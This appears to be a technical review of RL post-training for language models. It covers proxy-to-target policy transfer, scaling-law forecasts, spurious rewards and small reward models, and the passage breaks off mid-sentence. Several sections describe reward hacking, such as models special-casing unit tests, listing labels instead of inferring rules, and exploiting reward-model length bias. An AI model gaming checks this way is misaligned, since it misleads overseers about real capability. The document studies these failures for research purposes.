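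Fang and colleagues use the pretrained base of the target model, the student, as the reference. They subtract this base from the current student to get the preferences it acquired in later training, and they reinforce a preference only where the teacher's signal has the same sign. In five teacher-student pairings, with Qwen3 students of 1.7B to 8B, this beat OPD by 7.8 to 10.4 points in mathematics.

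Removing inherited preferences doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Composing What Each Teacher Learned*, subtracting them reduced the KL divergence between the student and its target distribution from 0.152 to 0.031. With three teachers combined, it also raised mathematics scores by 4.1 points. With two teachers combined, or with a single teacher for each update, accuracy was about the same either way.

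### Which targets can use the difference

Wu and colleagues applied four pairs, each with a Qwen3 expert, to three Qwen3 targets and three 7B models from the Qwen2.5 generation. Every Qwen3 target improved, by 9.8 to 29.1 points. Results for the Qwen2.5 targets depended on the reference.

| Qwen2.5 target | Score before transfer | Change with a Qwen3 reference (three pairs) | Change with Qwen2.5-3B as reference |
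|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8 | −1.79 to −1.64 | +6.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.9 | −2.46 to −0.05 | +2.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.8 | −0.08 to +2.72 | +5.76 |

With Qwen3 references, the changes ranged from −2.46 to 2.72 points, and Qwen2.5-7B lost almost all of its already limited ability. Switching to a Qwen2.5 reference while keeping the trained Qwen3-4B expert produced gains of 2.25 to 6.74 points instead. Even then, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 8.5, compared with 43.9 on the same tests for Skywork-7B, which descends from it.

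Transfer in the other direction, from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, works well. The Skywork and R1-Distill pairs both descend from Qwen2.5, and they improved Qwen3-8B by 32.2 and 24.6 points respectively. The 1.5B pairs that Feng and colleagues used also descend from Qwen2.5, and they improved Qwen3 targets too. So the pair and the target don't always have to share a generation, and a pair from one generation may help a target from another even if the reverse fails.

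One possible reason is the target's existing ability. Qwen3 models have had extensive training in reasoning, while the untuned Qwen2.5 models rarely solve these problems. Transfer reweights only the tokens to which the target already assigns high probability, so there is little to reinforce in a target that seldom starts a sound argument. This can't be the whole explanation, because changing only the reference made a clear difference.

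Raw KL distance between the reference and the untrained target did not predict how much the target gained. Qwen3-8B gained 29.1 points from a pair whose reference was at a distance of 1.23, and 24.6 from one at 2.85, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.7 points with a reference at only 0.34. The distance the target moved during training didn't predict the gain either. Qwen3-8B moved 0.06 when it gained 29.1 points, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved 0.10 with the standard 4B pair and gained nothing. Among the Qwen2.5 targets, nearer references gave better results, but they were also the references from the right generation, so the experiment can't show whether distance or generation was responsible.

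A larger target seems to be no obstacle within one model generation. *Waypoint-OPD* used a Qwen3-4B pair whose expert had gained 31.3 points from RL, averaged over seven sets of mathematics problems. Direct-OPD with this pair raised Qwen3-8B by 27.9 points, Qwen3-14B by 30.3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, by 27.9. Passing on the signal only where the early and late halves of the proxy's training agreed added another 2.2, 1.6 and 1.9 points. *Waypoint-OPD* did not train the three targets directly with RL, so it is unclear how much of the possible improvement these gains represent.

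The pattern in code was similar but weaker. Wu and colleagues report that the standard 4B pair raised Qwen3-8B's score by 2.3 points and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 6.4, while the R1-Distill expert with a Qwen2.5 reference raised Qwen3-8B's by 9.1. Using the untrained 4B model with the untrained 1.7B model as its reference had helped a little in mathematics, but it lowered the code score by 2.6 points.

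### How strongly to apply the shift

Fu and colleagues fitted curves to Qwen3-8B's average mathematics score at several values of $\lambda$ to find the best strength for each proxy. The curve peaked near 1.08 for the 4B proxy and near 1.57 for the 1.7B proxy. The formula for the best policy divides the shift by $\lambda$, so the target did best with about 93 per cent of the 4B model's shift and 64 per cent of the 1.7B model's.

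These values are approximate. With the 4B proxy, every setting tested from 0.75 to 1.1 gave an average between 44.1 and 45.2. At 1.5 the average fell to 38.7, but most of the drop came from one of the eight test sets, where the score fell from 52.0 to 19.8. Without that set, the average would have fallen by 2.7 points instead of 6.5.

The choice of $\lambda$ mattered much more for the 1.7B proxy. Wu and colleagues transferred its shift at $\lambda = 1$, and the target gained 9.8 points, compared with the proxy's own gain of 16.2. On the same eight test sets, Fu and colleagues reached 37.0 with $\lambda = 1.5$, a gain of about 18.6. The smaller gain at $\lambda = 1$ was therefore largely due to a poor setting rather than a limit of the small proxy. Wu and colleagues also used a single strength for the Qwen2.5 targets, so better settings might have improved some of the poor transfers there.

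Feng and colleagues also found that the best KL weight depends on the pair. A higher implicit reward went with worse accuracy in one setting and tracked the best run in another, so a developer can't simply choose the weight that maximises it. Their method adjusts the weight during training instead:

$$\lambda_{m+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\lambda_m\,(1 + 0.01\,\mathrm{sgn}(\bar r_m)),\; 0.5,\; 2.5\big)$$

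$\bar r_m$ is the average implicit reward at training step $m$, weighted by the target's token probabilities. If it is positive, the penalty weight rises by 1 per cent, which holds the target closer to its starting policy. If it is negative, the penalty weight falls by 1 per cent, which lets the target further lower the probability of tokens that RL made less likely in the proxy. Starting from 1, the weight takes about 93 consecutive increases to reach its ceiling of 2.5. After an initial correction, the average reward in these runs moved towards zero.

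### How much of each response to train on

Rollout length matters because the ratio between the two checkpoints may become less reliable late in a long response. Feng and colleagues suggest this is why Qwen3-1.7B scored higher on AIME when trained on 2,000 tokens of each response (48.8) than when trained on 6,000 (45.6).

They tracked the effect on 64 fixed long responses. At each position they averaged the proxy's policy shift over the target's 16 most likely tokens, then added up these averages along the response. For the untrained target, this running total fell in all 64 responses, meaning that the proxy's RL had discouraged the target's likely tokens. Training on any of the three lengths tested (2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens) raised the average total, and 6,000 tokens raised it most.

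A limit of 2,000 tokens is a sensible starting point for that pair, but not a general rule. Shorter limits did not consistently help, and the comparison of 48.8 with 45.6 comes from a single checkpoint after 40 steps. Fu et al. and Wu et al. got large gains with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. Many of their proxies were from the same generation as the target, which may have kept the ratio reliable for longer.

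### Warning signs during transfer

One measurement developers can watch while the target trains is its overlap with the expert, again counted over each model's 16 most likely tokens. With a task-trained pair, Qwen3-8B's overlap rose from 0.75 to about 0.81, or from 12 shared tokens to 13. With a pair that differed only in size, it drifted down to 0.78, and for the failing Qwen2.5 targets it stayed flat. However, Feng and colleagues saw accuracy improve in transfers between models with different reasoning styles while overlap remained low. Flat overlap is therefore a reason to investigate a run, but not enough on its own to stop it.

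Accuracy on new problems shows more clearly whether a pair is compatible. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned from an incompatible pair, its accuracy rose and at times spiked on the training problems but stayed near zero on validation problems. Transfer doesn't need a checker, so developers have to grade some rollouts separately to notice this failure.

None of these measurements would expose a transferred hack if the same flawed checker graded both the training and the validation problems.

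| Warning sign | Likely problem | What to try or check |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the expert stays flat | The target is not picking up the difference | Check validation accuracy first, then try a reference from the target's own generation |
| Training accuracy rises but validation accuracy does not | The target is fitting the training problems | Change the reference or the pair, since more training is unlikely to help |
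| The implicit reward stays large | The target may be writing text that both proxy checkpoints find very unlikely | Raise the KL weight or shorten the rollouts, and judge the result by validation accuracy |
| Validation accuracy peaks early and then falls | The KL weight is too low, as Fu and colleagues saw with the 4B proxy at $\lambda = 0.5$ | Raise the weight and restart from the original target |

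## Predicting the large run from gains and learning curves in small runs

Policy-shift transfer avoids training the target model on the original reward. Developers who plan to train on it directly can use small runs to forecast how well the large run will perform. Forecasts of longer training for the same model have held up well in published tests. There is less evidence for forecasts from small models to large ones, and a small model may improve for reasons that have little to do with the reward.

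### A curve for one model

Khatri and colleagues describe the progress of an RL run with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours of training, and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. $A$ is the ceiling, which the run would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the midpoint, where the run has made half of its total gain, and $B$ is the steepness. Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, with 16 responses to each. They usually ignored the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise fast and don't yet follow the curve.

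The longest run used the paper's own training recipe, ScaleRL, on a model with 8 billion parameters. The fitted values were $A$ = 0.645, $B$ = 1.70 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 10,909. At 50,000 GPU-hours, $(10{,}909/50{,}000)^{1.70}$ is 0.075, and 1/1.075 is 0.93, so the run had made 93 per cent of its total gain. At 100,000 GPU-hours, the same calculation gives 97.7 per cent.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the prediction. The researchers repeated the test with Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and training to 45,000. The later scores again followed the prediction.

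These extrapolations cover a large increase in compute but only a small increase in score. According to the fitted curve, the second half of the 8B run added less than 5 per cent of the total gain, or about 3 percentage points at most. For Scout, the extrapolated part covered the rise from 90 to 98 per cent of the gain, at most 6 points. A prediction of no further improvement would therefore have had only a small error. A forecast from before the midpoint would be a harder test, and more useful to a team that wants to stop its trial early.

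The prediction still depends on the choice of curve. A power law fitted to the same first 50,000 GPU-hours of the 8B run predicts that the model will eventually solve every problem, but the scores levelled off near 0.65. Three repeats of a standard ScaleRL run gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues suggest a margin of error of 0.02. If two rewards have fitted ceilings 0.01 apart, the trial doesn't show which has the higher ceiling.

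The sigmoid can only rise, so it can't predict a collapse. The researchers' run with a recipe based on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more responses were cut off at the length limit. With a batch size of 768, a run usually got worse and did not recover once 10 to 15 per cent of responses were cut off. The share of responses cut off is worth tracking alongside the curve.

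A sigmoid fitted to a proxy model's learning curve forecasts only a longer run of that model on the same data. Scout's ceiling of 0.71 could not have been calculated from the 8B model's curve. Khatri and colleagues leave scaling laws that cover model size to future work.

### Early leaders that lose

Three of the fitted curves for the 8B model show how methods that lead at small budgets can fall behind at large ones. The last two columns give the share of its own total gain that each set-up has made, calculated from the fitted values.

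| Set-up | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness | Ceiling | Gain made by 5,000 GPU-hours | Gain made by 50,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (batch size 768) | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 79% | 99.7% |
| Batch size 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 21% | 93% |
| Longer responses, up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 18% | 94% |

A team that compared scores after 5,000 GPU-hours would choose the standard set-up, which has the lowest ceiling of the three. The curve for the larger batch overtakes the standard one at about 38,000 GPU-hours if the starting pass rate was 0.3, and at about 57,000 if it was 0. Lowering the larger batch's ceiling by the 0.02 margin of error raises the 57,000 figure to about 94,000. The fits are much better for predicting that the ranking will reverse than for predicting when.

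The same thing can happen with rewards, as when the pass-rate reward for code led the binary one early in training and then lost its lead. Comparing fitted ceilings instead of current scores partly solves this if the runs differ only in the reward. Khatri and colleagues raised one recipe's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 only by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. If nobody noticed that the software had also changed, a difference that large between two runs would look like strong evidence about their rewards.

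### From several small models to a large one

To predict across model sizes, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B on mathematics with GRPO and a binary reward. They measured the failure rate $L$, which is 1 minus the pass rate, on 500 new problems. For a model with $N$ parameters and training compute $C$, they fitted

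$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

The slope $k(N)$ is the model's learning efficiency, meaning how quickly failures shrink as compute grows. It rises with model size, reaching half of $K_{\max}$ at $N_0$ parameters and approaching $K_{\max}$ for very large models. Tan and colleagues estimated $K_{\max}$ as 0.152 and $N_0$ as 17.4 billion, using only the base models from 0.5B to 32B. These values imply the following slopes.

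| Model size | Learning efficiency | Fall in failure rate from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.012 | 3% |
| 7B | 0.044 | 10% |
| 32B | 0.098 | 20% |
| 72B | 0.122 | 25% |

The fit did not use the 72B model, yet the slope it predicted for that model closely matched the actual training. This is the best evidence so far that small RL runs can forecast a larger model's learning curve. But the forecast took six model sizes, and a 1.5B proxy alone would have made RL look barely effective.

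The forecast gives the slope of the target model's curve but not its level. Tan and colleagues give no formula for the intercept $E(N)$, so a developer would need some measurements from the target model to place the curve. The constants also depend on the model family, although the law had the same form for Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B. The constants for the instruction-tuned Qwen models would give a 70B Llama model a slope of about 0.10, compared with 0.066 from Llama's own constants.

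A straight line on logarithmic axes never levels off either. Taken literally, the law implies that enough compute would eliminate failures, and the power law was wrong about Khatri's 8B run for the same reason. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues describe an alternative, an S-shaped curve with a minimum failure rate for each model size. It also matched the 72B run, but only after they fitted two of its values to the 72B model.

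The ranking of model sizes can also change during training. At equal compute, the 32B model was ahead of the 72B model at first, because a smaller model completes more training steps with the same compute. The best number of responses per problem (the group size) also depended on the compute budget. For 7B models, small groups did better when compute was scarce, and large groups did better when it was plentiful. Khatri and colleagues saw almost no effect from group size, but they held the total number of responses per step fixed, so larger groups did not use more compute.

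### Scores that extrapolate badly

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) tested similar forecasts on small neural networks that learn to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. These networks are not language models, and they learn with an older algorithm, but the study checks its predictions on larger runs unusually carefully.

Zheng and colleagues compared two measures of an agent's performance, mean episode return and Elo score. Mean episode return is the average total reward in a game, and Elo is the rating system used in chess. To compute Elo scores for single-player games, they ran every agent on the same 1,024 game instances and, for each pair of agents, counted a win for the one with the higher return. They then converted the win rates into ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that underlies reward models.

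Elo rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Laws fitted to results from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations predicted ratings of 1,152 for Starpilot and 2,043 for Craftax at $10^{18}$, and the best agents reached 1,111 and 2,088. At $10^{19}$, the forecasts were about 80 points too high in both games, an error of about 11 percentage points in the win rate. Forecasts of mean return were much less accurate in Starpilot, and in Craftax the law for mean return did not fit even the data used to derive it.

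Returns don't rise smoothly with skill because game designers choose the size of each reward, and a small improvement in skill may unlock a large reward. Elo is smoother because it ignores the margin of victory, but an agent that narrowly beats its rival in 99 games and does something disastrous in the hundredth gets an excellent rating. The size of a reward is important for safety, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Elo may be less informative where size is important.

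In Craftax, the ranking of two network sizes also reversed twice as compute grew, which a simple trend would miss. The larger network did better at $10^{14}$ operations, the smaller at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and the larger again at $10^{15}$. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents first learned to fight enemies, then largely stopped fighting as they learned to enter a dungeon, which gives more reward. An agent that replaces one skill with another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from training on more of the game for the same compute. The success rates for the two skills fit this explanation. The researchers doubt that scaling laws exist for every RL environment.

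### Carrying over settings and data choices

A forecast for the large run also assumes that someone will choose good settings for it, such as the batch size and the learning rate (the size of each update). Zheng and colleagues fitted laws for both at up to $10^{16}$ operations and tested them at ten times as much compute. In Starpilot, the predicted settings gave a mean return of 32.0, compared with 32.3 for the best combination in a full search. In Craftax, the figures were 63.5 and 64.8. The best batch size grew by a factor of about 2.5 in Starpilot and 1.8 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute, while the best learning rate hardly changed. Results from these games don't show whether such laws hold for RL on language models.

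The most direct evidence on choosing training data comes from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 ways of preparing pretraining data with a 125-million-parameter model, then compared the ranking with results from a 1-billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset. The rankings disagreed badly when the small model used a standard learning rate. In one comparison, slightly increasing the small model's learning rate changed which of two datasets ranked higher.

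The cause is visible in a single training step. With learning rate $\eta$, the change in validation loss is approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla \ell^{\top} H\, \nabla \ell$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss, $\ell_{\text{val}}$ is the validation loss and $H$ describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how well the training data points the model in the right direction. The second grows with the square of the learning rate and can reverse the order of two datasets. Wang and colleagues therefore train the small model with a tiny learning rate, which makes the second term negligible, and this raised the rank correlation between the two models to above 0.95.

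Part of this lesson probably applies to RL. Two rewards may need different learning rates, so testing both at one rate can favour whichever reward that rate happens to suit. The remedy of using a tiny learning rate is harder to transfer, because in RL the model generates its own training data and a tiny rate would keep the policy close to its starting point. Such a trial could show which reward produces better early gains, but the policy would hardly explore the behaviours it might otherwise discover later, including hacks.

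### Gains from random rewards

Improvement in a proxy model does not always show that the reward taught it something. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on correct rewards and on several that should have been useless, then measured its accuracy on MATH-500. The June 2025 version of the paper reports these gains.

| Reward given for | Gain in percentage points |
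|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters as much gain as correct rewards. The researchers acknowledge in their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that the pattern did not generalise beyond Qwen. OLMo2-7B, for example, improved substantially only with correct rewards.

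If rewards are random, the advantages of good and bad responses both average zero, so the updates should cancel out. *Spurious Rewards* argues that GRPO's clipping prevents them from cancelling exactly. Clipping stops an update from raising a token's probability beyond a set multiple of its old value, typically 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012. A token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. Behaviours that the model already favours therefore tend to become more common, whatever the reward.

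Qwen often reasons by writing code, and this habit is useful. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers using code rose from about 65 per cent to over 90 under spurious rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose along with it. In a model without such a habit, spurious rewards have nothing comparable to amplify.

Other researchers dispute this account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are. It also argues that stronger models suffer less damage because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to contamination, meaning that Qwen had probably already seen the test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B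 improved steadily with correct rewards, but training was unstable with random or incorrect rewards, and performance collapsed with inverted rewards.

Contamination can't explain everything, since Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, saw gains from random rewards on synthetic problems too. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training on more specialised data had begun. Both learned from the same responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the earlier checkpoint had written the responses, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. When the later checkpoint had written them, the later one gained 13.7 and the earlier one 2.9. The difference must come from the checkpoint being trained, because everything else was identical.

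The averages hide how much a single run's result depends on chance. In the first comparison, one of the 16 runs took the later checkpoint from 13.5 to 80 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the average gain of 4.5 points. A developer who tried a worthless reward once and happened to get that run would think the reward was excellent.

The gain from correct rewards also depends on the starting model. Two OLMo checkpoints each solved 3.5 per cent of the synthetic problems at the start, but their best runs with the same correct rewards reached 8.5 and 55 per cent. A proxy model's current score is therefore a poor guide to what it can learn, even among checkpoints with the same architecture and number of parameters.

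Random errors in a checker can also make a good reward look bad or a bad one look good. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain that such errors multiply the average learning signal by 1 minus the rate of false acceptances minus the rate of false rejections, so flipping 40 per cent of verdicts leaves a fifth of the signal. In experiments by Lv and colleagues that the survey covers, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 with that much noise, against 75.9 without it, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 per cent of verdicts were flipped. A trial on the Qwen model would have missed a serious fault in the checker that a trial on the Llama model would have made obvious.

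The natural safeguard is a control run with random rewards on the same proxy model. In the Qwen experiment, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points, which is a better measure of the reward's effect than the full 29.1-point gain. Random-reward results vary so much that the control needs several seeds. The prompt needs a control as well. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent compared with the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue, about several RL papers, that a trained model should at least beat the original with a few worked examples in its prompt.

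### The score that the curves forecast

Even when the gain is real and the curve fits, the curve predicts only the plotted score. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the average reward on held-out problems, and Tan and colleagues used the share of correct final answers. Both scores depend on a checker, so any flaw in the checker also affects the forecast.

Even with a sound checker, the score can rise without a matching improvement in the intended objective. In Khatri's runs with small batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving early while the validation pass rate continued to rise. Tan's models improved on several sets of mathematics problems but barely at all on code and science, and the 14B models got worse at logic puzzles. A curve fitted to mathematics results would not have predicted any of these shortfalls.

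With a faulty checker, the gap can be much wider. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhang and colleagues in which unit tests let some incorrect programs through. The flaw raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.20 points. In a study by Helff and colleagues, a logic checker tested only whether a proposed rule gave the right labels, and models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule. From about step 250, the training reward kept rising while the true score stalled.

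To forecast performance on the intended objective, developers would need a second curve, fitted to an independent measure such as stricter tests or human review of the same checkpoints. Researchers have fitted such pairs of curves for overoptimisation of learned reward models. Both curves would still describe only the proxy model, and reward hacking can change with model size. If a 7B target model starts to special-case its unit tests halfway through training, its pass rate will keep rising towards the ceiling, and a sigmoid may fit those scores as well as it would fit real progress.

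## When a smaller model supplies the reward

When there is no automatic checker, the reward model or judge may be several times smaller than the policy it trains. The judge has to score every rollout, so using a small one saves a lot of computing. A trial has to show that the judge's scores stay accurate on the policy's responses, including kinds it learns to write only during training.

### How comparisons become scores

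A reward model is usually a language model whose output layer produces a single number. The comparisons it learns from pair two responses that the policy wrote before RL. Under the Bradley–Terry model, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other. If the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores it one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

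The comparisons only constrain scores for responses like those in the data. If the longer answer in those comparisons was usually the better one, the reward model may learn to reward length, which works for answers of 50 to 200 words but fails at 2,000. RL pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, so the policy will learn to write 2,000-word answers if it can.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) measured this decay on a task of summarising Reddit posts. During ordinary RL on a 1B policy, a 1B reward model agreed with a larger one on only 52.9 per cent of pairs of the policy's own summaries, averaged over the run, where chance would give 50 per cent. A 2.8B reward model started out about as accurate and lost accuracy more slowly. However, each reward model scored a policy of its own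 size, so policy size may have contributed to the difference.

### A gold reward and the shape of overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before quality falls. Human labels were too expensive for the thousands of evaluations they needed, so they replaced people with a 6B-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained smaller reward models of 3M to 3B parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2B policy against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

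Distance from the starting policy is $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. The gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast optimisation helps at first and $\beta$ how strongly the reward model's errors catch up. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, then tested it at $n$ = 60,000, and the prediction held.

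Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

For best-of-$n$, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. For RL, a single $\alpha$ fitted every size, and only $\beta$ changed, shrinking as the reward model grew. To illustrate the formula with invented values, $\alpha$ could be 0.5, and $\beta$ could be 0.20 for a small reward model and 0.15 for a larger one.

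| | Smaller reward model | Larger reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| KL at the peak | 20 | 106 |
| Gold score at the peak | 0.90 | 1.55 |
| Gold score at distance 10.3 | 0.34 | 1.55 |

Reducing $\beta$ by a quarter allows five times as much KL before the peak. Because of the exponential, a modest error in estimating $\beta$ from small runs also puts the predicted stopping point far from the actual peak.

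The curves are averages over many prompts, and the scores for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter reward model scored a sponge highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave that answer 0.48. Among 100 responses, the reward model scored a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. Among 30,000, the reward model's top choice was a pothole, and the gold score rose back to 0.55.

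The amount of comparison data mattered too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and larger models did not need noticeably less data to improve on this.

### Policies of two sizes, one peak

Gao and colleagues expected a larger policy to exploit the reward model faster, but it did not, whether the reward model had 12 million parameters or 3 billion. This is the paper's most encouraging result for anyone hoping to test a reward model on a small policy. They optimised a 1.2B and a 6B policy against the same reward model. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between the training reward and the gold score was also nearly the same.

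A developer in that position could find the KL at which the gold score peaks for the 1.2B policy and use it as the limit for the 6B run. The limit has to be in KL rather than training steps, because the 6B policy had moved less after the same number of steps. It also has to come from an RL run, because RL uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ to reach a given score, and a limit measured with best-of-$n$ would stop RL much too early. The two methods are more alike when the gold score is plotted against the training reward, though RL peaked at a higher gold score.

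I would not put much weight on this result for current models because it rests on two model sizes, a factor of five apart. The paper's discussion includes the same caution.

The gold model shares its architecture with the small reward models, so their errors may be more alike than those of a reward model and a person. The set-up also leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues add that their GPT-3-era policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that the laws may not hold for policies that can.

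### What more comparisons can buy

Later work has extended the formulas more than it has retested the effect of policy size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. A small model trained this way may therefore fail by becoming too verbose, while a larger one fails in another way.

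Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one by treating optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. If intended values are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $m$ draws beats the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, and only a share $p$ of those is relevant to a given prompt. For a KL budget $K$, the gain in intended value therefore satisfies

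$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

With $p$ = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6 and the limit is 3.9 standard deviations. Using ten times as many comparisons raises the limit by only 14 per cent, to 4.45. Letting the KL exceed the logarithm cannot raise the limit, and it gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

In the experiments, a 70B gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and reward models of 0.6B to 4B were trained on them. The best gold score rose with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as predicted ($R^2$ = 0.992 for the 0.6B model), though $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990). For the 1.7B and 4B reward models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from one fixed 4B policy and ran no RL, so the law has not been tested on policies that learn to write new kinds of response, or on larger policies.

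### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can rank responses correctly and still train a policy poorly. Razin and colleagues trace part of the problem to low reward variance, meaning a small spread of scores over a policy's own responses to a prompt. When the spread is small, the training objective is nearly flat around the starting policy, so both the training reward and the intended value rise slowly.

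Suppose responses are poor, decent or excellent, and two reward models score them as follows.

| | Poor | Decent | Excellent | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model P | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 3 of 3 |
| Reward model Q | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2 of 3 |

A small policy writes poor and decent responses equally often. With reward signal P, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.45, and it quickly learns to write decent responses. Training with reward signal Q would lead it to write poor ones. A larger policy writes decent and excellent responses equally often. Its scores have a standard deviation of only 0.01 with P but 0.45 with Q, so its first policy-gradient step towards excellent responses is 45 times as large with Q. Yet P would have looked better than Q both in a trial on the small policy and on an accuracy benchmark.

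GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so a gap of 0.02 can count as much as a gap of 0.90. This makes P's small gaps usable only if its scores are precise. If the scores carry random errors of 0.05, GRPO magnifies the errors along with the gap, and many updates go the wrong way. Checking the spread of scores on the target's own responses needs no training or labels, so there is little reason to skip it.

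Malik and colleagues (2026) found that scores on *RewardBench 2*, their benchmark of reward-model accuracy, tracked the results of best-of-$n$ sampling well but those of RL less reliably. RL went worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. They advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of taking the published checkpoint. This favours a small judge from the target's own family, though shared descent isn't essential. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), GRPO with a Llama-based judge raised a Qwen2.5-3B policy's length-corrected win rate on a dialogue benchmark from 15.5 to 22.7 per cent.

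### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* whether a strong model can learn more from a weak model's labels than the weak model knows. They measured the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{student trained on true labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

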